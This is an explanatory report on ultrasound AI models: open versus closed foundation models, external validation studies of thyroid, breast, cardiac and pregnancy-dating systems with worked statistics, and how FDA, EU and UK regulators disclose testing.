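The finding is easier to check than the model. *Challenging DINOv3 Foundation Model under Low Inter-Class Variability* (2025) describes a pool of more than 188,000 images from all the public fetal datasets its researchers could find, and reports that pretraining on fetal scans consistently beat pretraining on photographs. Qin and colleagues saw a similar effect for outlining. Two generations of a general-purpose model both scored 82.3 before training on ultrasound, and afterwards the older one scored 89.7 and the newer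 one 86.9. But ultrasound pretraining is not always better. In *Benchmarking Ultrasound Foundation Models for Fetal Plane Classification* (2026), which compares models on scans from Spain and Africa, two of the four ultrasound models sometimes did worse than models pretrained on photographs.

The Danish team wanted to try USFM's method on its own images but could not, because USFM's developers had not published the pretraining code. It also found that two runs with the same settings and random seed diverged considerably, because the fastest standard software does not perform every calculation in the same order each time.

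### What a rebuilt model cannot show

Testing an open reproduction does not test the closed model. If the private training images contained a shortcut, such as calipers on most of the cancers, a model rebuilt from other images might not have learned it. Two models with similar accuracy can also make different mistakes. Suppose a closed model and its rebuilt version each misdiagnose 100 of the same 1,000 patients. If their errors are unrelated, they will both misdiagnose only about 10 of the same patients, so a list of the rebuilt model's mistakes would miss about 90 of the closed model's.

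Public data also leave out much of what hospitals see. *A texture-based framework for foundational ultrasound models* (2026) lists the eye among the body parts that open data typically under-represent, and tests its model on a private in-house set of eye scans. Thin coverage can make a model fragile in ways that an ordinary test does not reveal. US-JEPA beat URFM on gallbladder images, but when Radhachandran and colleagues sharply reduced the contrast, US-JEPA's score dropped by 47% and URFM's by 9%. They point out that gallbladders make up 0.27% of US-JEPA's pretraining images and 4% of URFM's. Rare diseases and poorly represented populations are likely to cause the same problem, and there may be no public test set that would expose it.

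Public test sets can also contain very few patients. The COVID-19 task in UltraBench 2 has 31,746 frames, but they come from 63 people, 20 of them in the test set. The fatty liver task has 11 test patients. One model got all 11 right with its encoder frozen and made mistakes after fine-tuning, but this difference reflects the small size of the test more than the quality of the model. A rare form of a disease may not appear in such a small group.

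Licences can also stop a good model from reaching patients. A research agreement may rule out clinical use, and a non-commercial licence may rule out selling the model as a product or using it in a private clinic. It is not always clear whether these terms also apply to weights trained on the images. A developer who wants an open model for clinical use would be safer leaving those datasets out, even though this leaves less training data.

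### Using an open model as a comparator

A good open model is useful even to a hospital considering a closed one, because the hospital can test both on scans from its own patients. The comparison shows how much accuracy, if any, the hospital would gain by accepting a system it cannot inspect. If the two perform equally well, the hospital has less reason to choose the closed model.

The comparison can also help find the closed model's errors. In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose the question is whether a lump is cancer. The two models would disagree about 180 patients, and an expert who reviewed only those would find 90 of the closed model's 100 mistakes. In practice, both models would probably get many of the same difficult cases wrong. If they shared 50 mistakes, they would disagree about 100 patients, and the expert would find only half of the closed model's errors. The expert would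 need a biopsy result or follow-up to be sure which model was right.

Whether an open model could replace a closed one depends on the task. The case is strongest for outlining, where freely available models already lead the public tests. Qin and colleagues report that their open model SonoBase beat the strong general medical model MedSAM3 on all 14 datasets that MedSAM3 had not trained on, with an average overlap of 89.6 against 77.6. The case is weaker for ejection fraction, where EchoJEPA's private version is well ahead, and for cancer diagnosis, where even the best model in UltraBench 2 makes many mistakes. A hospital would also need someone to validate and maintain the open model. Munim and colleagues describe their models as research artifacts that need clinical validation before anyone uses them on patients.

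## Testing a model on patients it has never seen

A hospital can externally validate a closed system on its own patients, as long as it supplied none of the training data. How useful the result is depends largely on what the testers decide before the test begins.

### Planning the test

The testers first define the intended use, including the patients, operators and machines, and what doctors will do with the answer. The definition needs to be specific enough to determine which patients belong in the test and what counts as a mistake, such as "advises whether a lump found at screening needs a biopsy" rather than "finds breast cancer". Results can depend heavily on the exact use. In a study that Elnaeem describes, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients using Caption Guidance, software that coaches the operator during a heart scan. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans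 good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle, but only 57.5% good enough to assess the size of the inferior vena cava, a large vein that enters the heart.

Next, the testers record the software version and keep it unchanged until the test ends. Elnaeem warns that manufacturers' updates can alter a system's performance, and advises departments to recheck its measurements after each update.

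The patients should be consecutive, meaning everyone who meets the criteria during a set period, because a selection from the archive tends to favour clear images and obvious diagnoses. But consecutive patients include few cancers. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within five points either way, testers need roughly 250 cancers, which means 25,000 patients if 1% of patients have cancer. Many testers therefore add cancer cases. This has little effect on the measured sensitivity if the added cancers are typical, but testers then have to recalculate the predictive values for an ordinary clinic.

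Testers also have to settle the reference standard and the threshold in advance. If they try ten thresholds and publish the best result, that threshold suits the patients they tested and will probably do worse on the next ones. *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* describes an earlier Google project that avoided this by using a preselected threshold to detect babies lying in the wrong position. The system found all 21 of them among 189 women, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could still be 84%.

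Scans that the system cannot process belong in the results. Suppose it rejects the scans of 8 of 100 patients with cancer and detects cancer in 83 of the other 92. Its sensitivity is 90% if the testers ignore the rejected scans and 83% if they count them as missed. A clinic that repeats rejected scans might do better than 83%, but it would have to pay for the extra scans.

Finally, the testers choose which subgroups to report, such as makes of scanner or age groups, and set a minimum size. *EchoAlign* (Aly, Taratynova and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of heart ultrasound models, left out subgroups with fewer than 100 examinations. In the remaining subgroups, it scored a finding only if at least ten examinations showed it and at least ten did not. Ten is still very few, so a poor subgroup result is a reason to test more patients before drawing a conclusion.

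A study planned in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa follows much of this advice. Its protocol, *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system*, sets a target of 969 pregnant women at 13 health facilities. A sonographer will measure each fetus to provide the reference age. A midwife will then use the commercial system, ScanNav FetalCheck, with the same type of handheld scanner. The women will return for a second visit between 14 and 27 weeks, so the test will also cover later pregnancy.

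### Why ThyNet's accuracy fell from 89% to 64%

The thyroid system ThyNet had an accuracy of 89.1% in its developers' study and 64% in a later one, which the review by Lu and colleagues treats as a failed replication. In the later study, *Risk stratification of indeterminate thyroid nodules using ultrasound and machine learning algorithms* (2021), Gild, Chan and colleagues, an Australian-led team, tested two models on 88 patients who had surgery after their needle samples were indeterminate (Bethesda III). Other researchers had trained one of the models, mainly on nodules with a clear diagnosis. *Beyond genomics* (2025), a review by Jassal, Edwards and colleagues of AI for indeterminate nodules, identifies this model as ThyNet and reports that Gild and colleagues did not retrain or adjust it. The abstract of the 2021 study includes neither the name nor the 64%, so both depend on the review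 by Jassal and colleagues.

The study was therefore an external validation of the original model on a much harder mix of cases. A needle sample gives a clear answer for most nodules, and Jassal and colleagues put the indeterminate share at 20% to 25%. If a model classified 95% of clear-cut nodules and 64% of indeterminate ones correctly, and four out of five nodules were clear-cut, its accuracy would be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 64%, or about 89%. These figures are invented, but they show that both published results could be correct for the same model.

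The review also contains enough detail to work out how many of the 88 nodules were cancers. Gild and colleagues' second model, which was trained on these nodules, had a sensitivity of 82%, a specificity of 59%, a positive predictive value of 56% and a negative predictive value of 84%. The only whole numbers that fit these figures are 34 cancers and 54 benign nodules. Calling every nodule benign would therefore have been right for 54 of the 88 (61%), only two fewer than ThyNet got right.

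ThyNet could still be useful despite this result, because accuracy is a poor measure here. The second model's accuracy works out at 68%, yet it found 28 of the 34 cancers. (The review's table gives 74%, probably because someone copied the AUC of 0.74 into the wrong column.) Judging ThyNet fairly would require its sensitivity and specificity on these patients, which the review does not give. The sample also had only 88 nodules, so ThyNet's true accuracy on similar patients could be anywhere from about 53% to 73%.

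Another team later retrained ThyNet on 1,670 nodules from a different indeterminate category, Bethesda IV, and reached 80.4%. They tested the new weights on patients from the same hospitals, so the result does not show how well the original model works.

Jassal and colleagues also report that AIBx, another thyroid model, was 53.0% accurate on 155 indeterminate nodules. They give a sensitivity of 96.3% for AIBx and 63.0% for a European scoring system for doctors. But the accuracies and predictive values are consistent with these two sensitivities only if they are swapped. AIBx therefore probably missed more than a third of the cancers, not fewer than one in twenty as reported.

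A model's low score on difficult nodules is easier to interpret if doctors read the same ones. *Deep learning for classification of thyroid nodules on ultrasound* (Weng, Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUC of only 0.69 for a thyroid model on 378 nodules scanned with machines unlike those in its training data. Four experienced radiologists scored between 0.63 and 0.66 on the same nodules. The model did no worse than the radiologists, but a hospital might still want a higher score than either achieved.

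### Koios DS on a year of thyroid scans

Commercial systems can be tested in the same way, and these tests matter most for them because buyers seldom see the training data. *Assessment of the Diagnostic Performance of a Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* (Ashton, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) tested Koios DS Thyroid on a year of consecutive scans from Duke University Hospital and an affiliated community hospital. Only 32 of the 649 nodules were cancers.

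The table compares recommendations for a needle biopsy. The last row combines the radiologist's report with the "AI-adapter", a score that Koios uses to adjust the estimated risk. The counts are worked out from the published percentages.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers sent for biopsy (of 32) | Benign nodules sent for biopsy (of 617) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 81% | 43% | 26 | About 352 |
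| Koios DS alone | 69% | 63% | 22 | About 228 |
| Radiologists with the AI-adapter | 81% | 53% | 26 | About 290 |

Koios DS alone would have avoided needle biopsies of about 124 nodules but missed four more cancers than the radiologists did. The difference in specificity is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference of four cancers might be, because the range of uncertainty for Koios's sensitivity is 50% to 83%. Both had an AUC of 0.70, so Koios was no better at telling cancers from benign nodules and mainly used a stricter threshold.

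The combination looks best, with 17% fewer biopsies recommended and no more cancers missed. But the researchers calculated this result afterwards from existing reports. Radiologists who saw the score during an examination might ignore it or trust it too much. The study also left out nodules without a reliable diagnosis, so the sample was less complete than "consecutive" suggests. A buyer would need to ask Koios whether either hospital supplied training scans before calling this an external validation.

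Elnaeem describes a different kind of study for the company's breast product, in which 15 doctors read 900 breast lesions with and without Koios. With Koios, their average AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.87, and they agreed with one another more often. They worked from saved images, without the live scan or the patient's history, so the study is weaker evidence about daily practice than its size suggests.

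### A breast study with 14 cancers

Radiologists classify a breast lump as BI-RADS 3 if it is "probably benign", with an expected cancer risk below 2%. They usually recommend another scan in six months instead of a biopsy. *Predicting Very Early-Stage Breast Cancer in BI-RADS 3 Lesions of Large Population* (Wang, Li and Lin, 2025) describes a model trained to find the cancers among these lumps. The main test set had 14 cancers and 204 benign lumps from the hospital that supplied the training data.

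| Measure | Count | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 11 of 14 cancers flagged | 79% | 49% to 95% |
| Specificity | 170 of 204 benign lumps cleared | 83% | 77% to 88% |
| Positive predictive value | 11 of 45 flagged lumps were cancers | 24% | Depends on case mix |
| Negative predictive value | 170 of 173 cleared lumps were benign | 98% | Depends on case mix |

The test set included too few cancers to show whether the model finds nearly all of them or only half. Because 94% of the lumps were benign, the negative predictive value would be high even if the model missed half of the cancers.

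The positive predictive value of 24% also depends on an unusually high cancer rate of 6.4%. If the rate were 1%, which is realistic for this category, the calculation would be:

PPV = (0.786 × 0.01) ÷ (0.786 × 0.01 + 0.167 × 0.99) = 0.045

Here 0.786 is the sensitivity and 0.167 is the share of benign lumps that the model flags. Of 10,000 women with one such lump each, the model would flag about 1,730. About one in 22 of these women, or 79, would have cancer, and the model would miss another 21 cancers. In the screening studies that Berg and colleagues cite, the cancer rate was even lower, at 0.4%, which would put the PPV below 2%.

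All of the model's own ratios match their counts, apart from small rounding differences, but other rows of the same table contain errors. The table lists a positive predictive value of 0.945 for a simpler model that used only images of blood flow, but the count is 12 of 127, or 0.094. A review that copied the 0.945 would report that this model was right about almost all the lumps it flagged, when it was wrong about nine in ten. The same model's specificity is listed as 0.466, but the count is 89 of 204, or 0.436. For two other models, the counts behind the negative predictive value do not fit the rest of the row. The table gives 127 of 131 where it should give 103 of 107, and 121 of 124 where it should give 109 of 112.

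The test set had also influenced the model's design, because Wang and colleagues compared four standard networks on it and built their model from the best one. Their external test, on 200 lumps from another hospital, was more independent. The model flagged 48 lumps, including 7 of the 8 cancers, and cleared 151 of the 192 benign lumps. But all 153 patients in this test had had a biopsy, which is unusual for BI-RADS 3, so their doctors probably had some reason for concern. At the first hospital, the researchers excluded 5,999 of 6,578 patients because they had neither a biopsy nor three years of follow-up.

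Wang and colleagues conclude that the model outperformed six experienced radiologists, none of whom found more than one of the eight external cancers. But doctors had already classed every cancer in the set as probably benign. Cancers that doctors recognise easily would have been in a higher category and so outside the study. Almost any model will compare well with doctors on a test made up only of cancers that doctors tend to miss.

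### Six heart models on 18 outside centres

Aly and colleagues compared EchoAlign, a vision-language model for heart scans, with five other models that anyone can download. They froze each encoder, trained a simple final layer for each task and scored all six models on the same examinations. The largest test used 11,797 private examinations from 18 centres that had supplied none of EchoAlign's training data. The other tests used public scans from one Boston hospital (MIMIC-IV-ECHO) and CardioBench, a collection of smaller public datasets. The table shows average AUCs.

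| Model | 18 private centres (34 tasks) | MIMIC-IV-ECHO (29 tasks) | CardioBench (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoAlign | 0.918 | 0.869 | 0.826 |
| EchoPrime | 0.899 | 0.863 | 0.856 |
| PanEcho | 0.882 | 0.829 | 0.826 |
| EchoCLIP | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.812 |
| EchoJEPA | 0.864 | 0.838 | 0.861 |
| EchoFM | 0.834 | 0.800 | 0.866 |

EchoAlign clearly outperforms the other models only on the private data. Its results do not differ significantly from EchoPrime's on MIMIC-IV-ECHO or from any other model's on CardioBench, where the test sets are small (one has only four patients with the condition).

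The private data came from iCardio.ai, which has three authors on the paper and also supplied EchoAlign's training data. The 18 centres were new to the model, but their reports came through the same company, and the correct answers came from those reports. EchoAlign may therefore have had an advantage from having learned how such reports describe the heart. It may also be a better model. When Aly and colleagues trained EchoAlign and a copy of EchoPrime's method on the same 30,000 examinations, EchoAlign scored 0.869 and the copy 0.803, although the two methods used different amounts of video and computing.

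Outsiders can download EchoAlign's weights and evaluation code and rerun the public tests, but they cannot repeat the private test, which provides the best evidence for the model. EchoJEPA's pretraining included the videos used to test it on MIMIC-IV-ECHO. Aly and colleagues point this out and do not count that result as external.

A model with a high average score can still be worse at the task a hospital needs. EchoPrime was better than EchoAlign at detecting narrowing of the aortic valve in both large tests. It was also better at estimating the ejection fraction, with a typical error of 6.7 percentage points on MIMIC-IV-ECHO, compared with 7.9 for EchoAlign.

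### Google's pregnancy dating study in Chicago and Nairobi

Doctors need to know how far along a pregnancy is to judge whether the baby is growing normally, but many clinics have nobody trained to measure a fetus. In a "blind sweep", the operator moves the probe across the abdomen along set paths without having to interpret the picture, and a model estimates the fetus's age from the video. Most of the evidence comes from richer countries. Only one of the 17 studies in an earlier review of such models came from a low- or middle-income country, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings*.

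In July 2026, Angelica Willis and colleagues at Google Research published a study in *JAMA Network Open* testing an AI model that estimates gestational age from ultrasound. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* gives the main results. The team adapted an existing model using data from 120 women in Chicago, then tested it on another 192 there and 193 in Nairobi, all between 16 and 36 weeks pregnant. The average error was 4.1 days in Chicago and 4.3 in Nairobi. Overall it was 4.2 days, compared with 4.5 for the standard clinical method. To call the model "non-inferior", the team required evidence that its error was at most one day larger than the standard method's, and the model easily met that requirement.

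Only the Nairobi result is an external validation, because the women used to adapt the model came from Chicago. The error barely rose, which is encouraging, but there were only two operators in Chicago and three in Nairobi, none with earlier ultrasound experience. The system rejected 7.9% of sweeps in Chicago and 1.8% in Nairobi. The Chicago operators had a handout, verbal instructions and a short demonstration, while those in Nairobi had six hours of practical training. The extra training may explain the lower rejection rate in Nairobi, though the patients and cities also differed. A clinic planning to use the system would also want to know how many women got no estimate, because one rejected sweep matters little if the woman's other sweeps work.

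Small differences in days are hard to interpret because the reference age is itself an estimate. If the reference is two days out, a perfect model appears to be two days wrong. In *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence*, Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by having two sonographers measure each fetus independently and running the AI twice. The sonographers' disagreement indicates how much error comes from measurement, which the researchers could allow for when judging the AI.

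### Whether a report rests on the image

Report-writing assistants need a further test, because a model can write a plausible report while using little of the image. Most thyroid reports mention the same few features, so a model that always writes a typical report will often be right.

The usual scores for a drafted report do not show whether the images support it. Yan and colleagues used two such scores to test LUMI on 975 examinations from the same institutions as its training data, so this was not an external validation. They measured how closely the wording of each draft matched the doctor's report, and had another AI model compare the findings. Yang and colleagues found that doctors often mention things visible only during the live scan. A draft that includes one of these by guesswork scores higher, although the model had no image of it.

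*Ultrag-Bench* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 138,832 images from 40 public datasets in which experts had already outlined organs or lesions. The model answers a question, such as which organ lies in the upper centre of the image, and marks the region that supports its answer. The paper uses a stricter measure, "grounded accuracy", which counts an answer only if it is correct and the marked region overlaps sufficiently with the expert's outline. The area they share must be at least half of the total area they cover.

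| System | Correct answers | Correct answers with the right region |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 6.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 36.7% | 0.6% |
| UltraG-Agent | 59.7% | 45.3% |

UltraG-Agent is Zhu and colleagues' own system. A language model chooses what to look for, a specialist ultrasound model called UltraSAM3 outlines it, and the language model writes an answer based on the outline's position and size. When the team replaced UltraSAM3 with a general-purpose outlining model, grounded accuracy fell to zero.

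A low score does not prove that a model guessed, because many language models are bad at drawing outlines. MedGemma may have used the right part of the image and then marked it poorly. A high score is more informative, but it covers only whether a structure is present, what it is, where it is and how large it appears. The benchmark excludes diagnoses because an outline cannot show whether a lump is cancer. All the images are public, so before relying on the result, a buyer should find out whether UltraSAM3 had trained on any of them.

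A hospital can try simpler tests that don't need outlines. It can have the model write a report on one patient, then submit another patient's images with the same instructions. If the text hardly changes, it is not based on the images. The hospital can also submit an image with the lump painted out. The report should then no longer mention the lump, although the painting may leave traces that cause the model to make errors. These tests can reveal that a model is not using the images, but passing them does not show that every sentence in a report is correct.

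### What testers can learn by submitting scans

Most of the tests in this section need only query access, which means sending scans to a system and receiving its answers. The comparison of heart models also needed access to the models' internal features, because Aly and colleagues trained new final layers on them. With query access alone, testers can measure accuracy on their own patients, compare makes of scanner and count rejected images. They can submit the same scan twice to see whether the answer changes, or add measurement marks to check for a shortcut they already suspect. If the system returns a risk score rather than only "biopsy" or "no biopsy", they can also calculate the AUC and try other thresholds.

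Testers who can only query a model cannot see what was in its training data, so a high score could still come from leakage unless the test scans were taken after the model was trained. Testers can run further experiments to look for the cause of a mistake, but they will find only the causes they think to test.

A test can also miss rare mistakes. If a system makes no dangerous errors in 300 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In a clinic that does 20,000 scans a year, that would be 200 dangerous errors a year.

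The developer can also change a hosted model during the test without telling anyone. Testers can check for this by submitting the same 50 scans at the beginning and the end. If the system normally gives the same answer to the same scan, different answers suggest an update, but matching answers do not rule one out. The test scans are no longer secret once the developer has received them, so testers need new ones for the next version unless a contract forbids the developer from keeping the old ones.

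### What a randomised trial can settle

Accuracy tests do not show whether patients are better off. *Ask a Scientist* (Lanquist, 2026), a post on Google's blog, presents the blind-sweep work as a way to get more people the prenatal ultrasounds they need. The study in Chicago and Nairobi measured errors in days, but not whether more women had scans or fewer babies came to harm.

A randomised trial can answer such questions without the developer disclosing the model's weights, its training data or anything else. Researchers randomly assign patients or clinics to care with the system or usual care, then compare missed cancers, unnecessary biopsies or complications at birth. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a large enough difference is very likely due to the use of the system. The measured effect includes how doctors respond to the system, since they may overrule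 it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. Aly and colleagues call a prospective trial the next step for EchoAlign, to measure its effect on missed diagnoses and reading time.

The main difficulty is that the trial needs many patients. Suppose 1% of patients have cancer, and doctors find 80% of the cancers on their own and 90% with the system. A trial with 10,000 patients in each group would include about 100 cancers per group and have only about an even chance of showing a statistically significant improvement. Researchers would also have to follow patients for a year or more to learn which cancers doctors missed in each group.

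A trial also does not show why the system did or did not help. If it helped because it had learned a shortcut that happens to work in the trial hospitals, the result would still be positive, but the benefit could disappear elsewhere. The result applies only to the version tested, which the manufacturer may have replaced by the time the researchers publish.

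## What regulators require and what the public record shows

Regulators seldom require a randomised trial before a diagnostic AI system goes on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a confidential file from the manufacturer and then publishes a short summary. For a closed system, that summary may be the only official description of its testing available to buyers.

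### How 510(k) clearance works

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer chooses a device that is already legally on sale, called the predicate, and argues that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The new device must have the same intended use and either work in the same way or differ only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it does differ, the manufacturer must also show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. Once cleared, the new device can itself serve as a predicate, so a chain of clearances can lead back to a device that worked quite differently.

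When regulators clear a device by comparing it with an older product, the manufacturer does not have to show that patients do better. Most AI devices don't have to be tested on patients before they go on sale, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

The FDA sees far more than it publishes. A manufacturer's submission contains the software documentation, the risk analysis, and the test methods and results, and reviewers can ask for more. FDA scientists have also tested devices' algorithms in a variety of clinical situations and tried to "break" them, a former employee told Reuters. The public gets the clearance letter, the intended use and a summary that the manufacturer writes. The rules require only a brief discussion of the tests in this summary. A manufacturer can also omit the summary and instead promise to send safety and effectiveness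 information, excluding trade secrets, to anyone who asks.

### What the summary for Sonio Detect v3 contains

Sonio Detect checks pregnancy scans while the operator is scanning. It recognises standard views, such as the four chambers of the heart, looks for the structures each view should contain, and highlights anything missing. The FDA cleared version 3 on 16 March 2026 as equivalent to version 2. The FDA's public file on Sonio Detect v3 (2026) describes two differences. Version 3 draws boxes around some views and structures, and it relies on AI alone, whereas version 2 also used other methods, such as colour analysis for Doppler images.

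| Topic | What the summary gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A statement that the test images were independent of them | Everything else, including the number of patients and where they had their scans |
| Test set | 22,496 images | The number of patients |
| Test sites | "Geography" as the name of a subgroup | The hospitals and countries |
| Case mix | Intended use from 11 to 41 weeks of pregnancy | How many images came from each stage, and how many showed an abnormal fetus |
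| Scanners | GE, Canon, Philips and Samsung | The number of images from each make |
| Reference standard | Nothing | Who decided the right answers, and how often they disagreed |
| Subgroups | Eight names, including maternal age, body mass index and race or ethnicity | All the results |
| Accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity, mostly for groups of views or structures | Results for most individual views and structures |

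The word "independent" does not settle the most important question, which is whether the training data excluded only the test images, all images from the test patients, or all images from the test hospitals. If only the test images were excluded, leakage between frames of the same fetus would still be possible. The test would be an external validation only if the test hospitals were excluded. One more sentence in the summary would have made this clear without revealing anything about how the software works.

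For the 40 views from later pregnancy, the average sensitivity is 90.1% and the specificity is 99.3%, but that specificity could still mean about one wrong label for every four images. If Sonio scored every image against all 40 views, each image had 39 chances of a wrong label, and at 0.7% each that makes 0.27 wrong labels per image. The summary does not describe how Sonio combined the views, so the real number may be lower.

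Averages can also hide weaker performance on individual structures. The summary reports separate results for a few structures, including the palate in later pregnancy. The software's specificity for the palate at that stage is 80%, so it reported a palate in one out of five images that did not show one.

The confidence intervals give a rough idea of how much data lies behind each result, even though the counts are missing. For the thalami, two structures deep in the brain, sensitivity in early pregnancy is 81.5%, with an interval of 75.1% to 87.1%. The interval reaches about 6 points either way, which means a standard error of about 0.031. If the images are independent of one another, the number of images showing the thalami is roughly:

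n = 0.815 × 0.185 ÷ 0.031² ≈ 157

Some results can therefore be based on fewer than 200 images even when the headline total is 22,496. The summary gives a sensitivity of 100% for recognising female sex, with an interval of 100% to 100%, although no finite test can rule out all error.

Sonio did no clinical study, and according to the summary, none was needed to show equivalence. Omitting one is easier to defend here than for a system that diagnoses cancer, because Sonio Detect does not diagnose and the operator can overrule it. But an operator who trusts a wrong "verified" mark may end the scan without a proper view of the heart, and testing the software on saved images can't show how often that happens.

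### How many cleared devices have trials behind them

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a review published in *PLOS Digital Health*, Lunde (2026) looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. The search covered the FDA's database, a radiology catalogue, the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov and the medical index PubMed. It found that 34 devices (2.5%) had a link to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Twelve had posted results and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Only three (0.2%) had been tested in a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

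These counts are probably somewhat low, because a trial in another country's registry, or one that does not name the product, would be easy to miss. The figure of 12 publications makes sense only if it refers to the registered trials, since accuracy studies have been published on many more products, including Koios DS. It would be strange to demand a trial measuring deaths for software that only sharpens an image or labels a view.

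Still, trials would be normal for these devices only if Lunde had missed many times more than the review found. Lunde partly blames the reliance on predicates, since a company that can get clearance by comparison with an existing device has little reason to pay for a trial. The review also warns that other countries often treat FDA clearance as sufficient, so a barely tested product can reach poorer countries without anyone testing it there. This is a particular concern for ultrasound because developers promote AI as a way to offer scans where there are no trained operators.

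### American guidance

The FDA's main guidance on AI software, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is still a draft. It covers what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage a device after its release. Its appendices include an example model card, which is a short structured description of a model, and an example 510(k) summary that contains one. Summaries in this form would be much more useful to outsiders. But the guidance is not binding, and Sonio's summary, written more than a year later, has no model card. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the guidance is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

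Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned changes to its AI, and how it will test them, in the original submission. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. The manufacturer can then fix a known weakness sooner, but the software in a hospital may be newer than the version in the public summary, so a buyer should ask which version the published figures describe.

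Software that drafts reports is already reaching the market by the 510(k) route. DeepHealth, a radiology software company, got clearance in the summer of 2026 for a tool that finds and characterises breast lesions on ultrasound and writes a report, according to Reuter (2026), in *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports*. The FDA has not yet settled its approach to generative AI, the kind that composes new text or images. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. (Anyone searching the agency's website should now try two terms. A banner on pages such as the FDA's *Medline Removes or Corrects All Medline Brand Beds and Accessories* (2026) explains that federal agencies are replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence",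 or SI.)

### European rules on data

The EU's AI Act is more specific about data. As passed in 2024, it treats medical AI as high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess the product. Developers of high-risk systems must document where their data came from and how they selected, cleaned and labelled it. They must also look for bias and gaps, and check that the data suits the people and places where the system will operate. This covers much of the provenance record an outsider would want for an ultrasound model.

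These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date back, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. (The timeline dates the amending law to 29 May 2026. That is probably an error, because the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, announced Parliament's approval in June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's at the end of that month.)

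The amendments also aim to remove double regulation, as Wery (2026) notes in *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* Medical devices already have their own EU law, so manufacturers need to check the amended text to see which data duties will apply to them directly. Until 2028, the medical device law remains the main control. It requires technical documentation and clinical evidence, but a public summary of that evidence only for implants and the highest-risk devices. Most ultrasound AI is in neither group.

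### The British position

The UK regulates medical AI under its general law on medical devices, through the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). In September 2026, an independent commission set up by the MHRA proposed a different approach. According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), new models would start under close supervision and get fuller authorisation once they had performed well in practice. Monitoring would continue for as long as a device was in use. The public would be able to look up safety information about a specific device, including adverse incidents.

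The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). According to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), the MHRA opened applications the same day for a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out ways to regulate AI. This phase covers monitoring devices after they go on sale. The government's acceptance of the recommendations does not mean they have been put into practice, and a public search tool for incidents would not show what data a model was trained on.

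| Jurisdiction | What the regulator or assessor sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 510(k) | Software documentation, risk analysis, test methods and results | Clearance letter, intended use, and a short summary or an offer to supply information |
| EU, AI Act duties planned for August 2028 | Technical documentation, including the origin, selection and labelling of the training data | No required account of the training data for AI in medical devices |
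| UK, proposals accepted in October 2026 | Performance in real use throughout the device's life | Searchable safety information, including adverse incidents |

Buyers can get more information than the public. The AI Act will require developers to give users instructions that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, describe its datasets. A hospital in any country can also make further disclosure a condition of the contract.

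### The complaint about Sonio Detect

After a device goes on sale, manufacturers, hospitals and others can send the FDA reports of malfunctions and injuries, and many of these are public. Reuters found one about Sonio Detect. The person who filed it wrote that the AI algorithm "is faulty and wrongly labels fetal structures", and that it associated them with the wrong body parts. The report contained no mention of harm to patients. Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio, told Reuters that the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked Sonio to do anything.

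Reuters gives two dates for the complaint, June 2025 in the article and June 2022 in the caption to the quotation. The date affects which version the complaint could be about. The FDA received the submission for version 2 in 2024, the year given by the first two digits of its number, K240406. A complaint from 2022 would therefore have to be about something earlier, while one from 2025 could be about version 2, the predicate for the current product. Both dates are before the clearance of version 3, so the complaint isn't evidence about the software that Sonio sells now.

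The public summary for version 3 does not mention the complaint. It states that version 2 had no design-related recall, but the same is true of many products that users have complained about. A hospital considering Sonio Detect could ask the company for the report number, the software version, the images involved and the result of any investigation. If the company found and fixed a fault, the hospital could then check the fix on its own scans. The complaint is worth following up, but a single unverified report with no example images does not establish whether the software is safe.

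### Why reports cannot give an error rate

The FDA's reports don't give the total number of errors or the number of scans, so readers can't calculate an error rate from them. The agency warns that reports often lack detail, that it removes trade secrets from them, and that it sometimes receives several about one incident. Usually only the manufacturer knows the number of scans, if anyone does.

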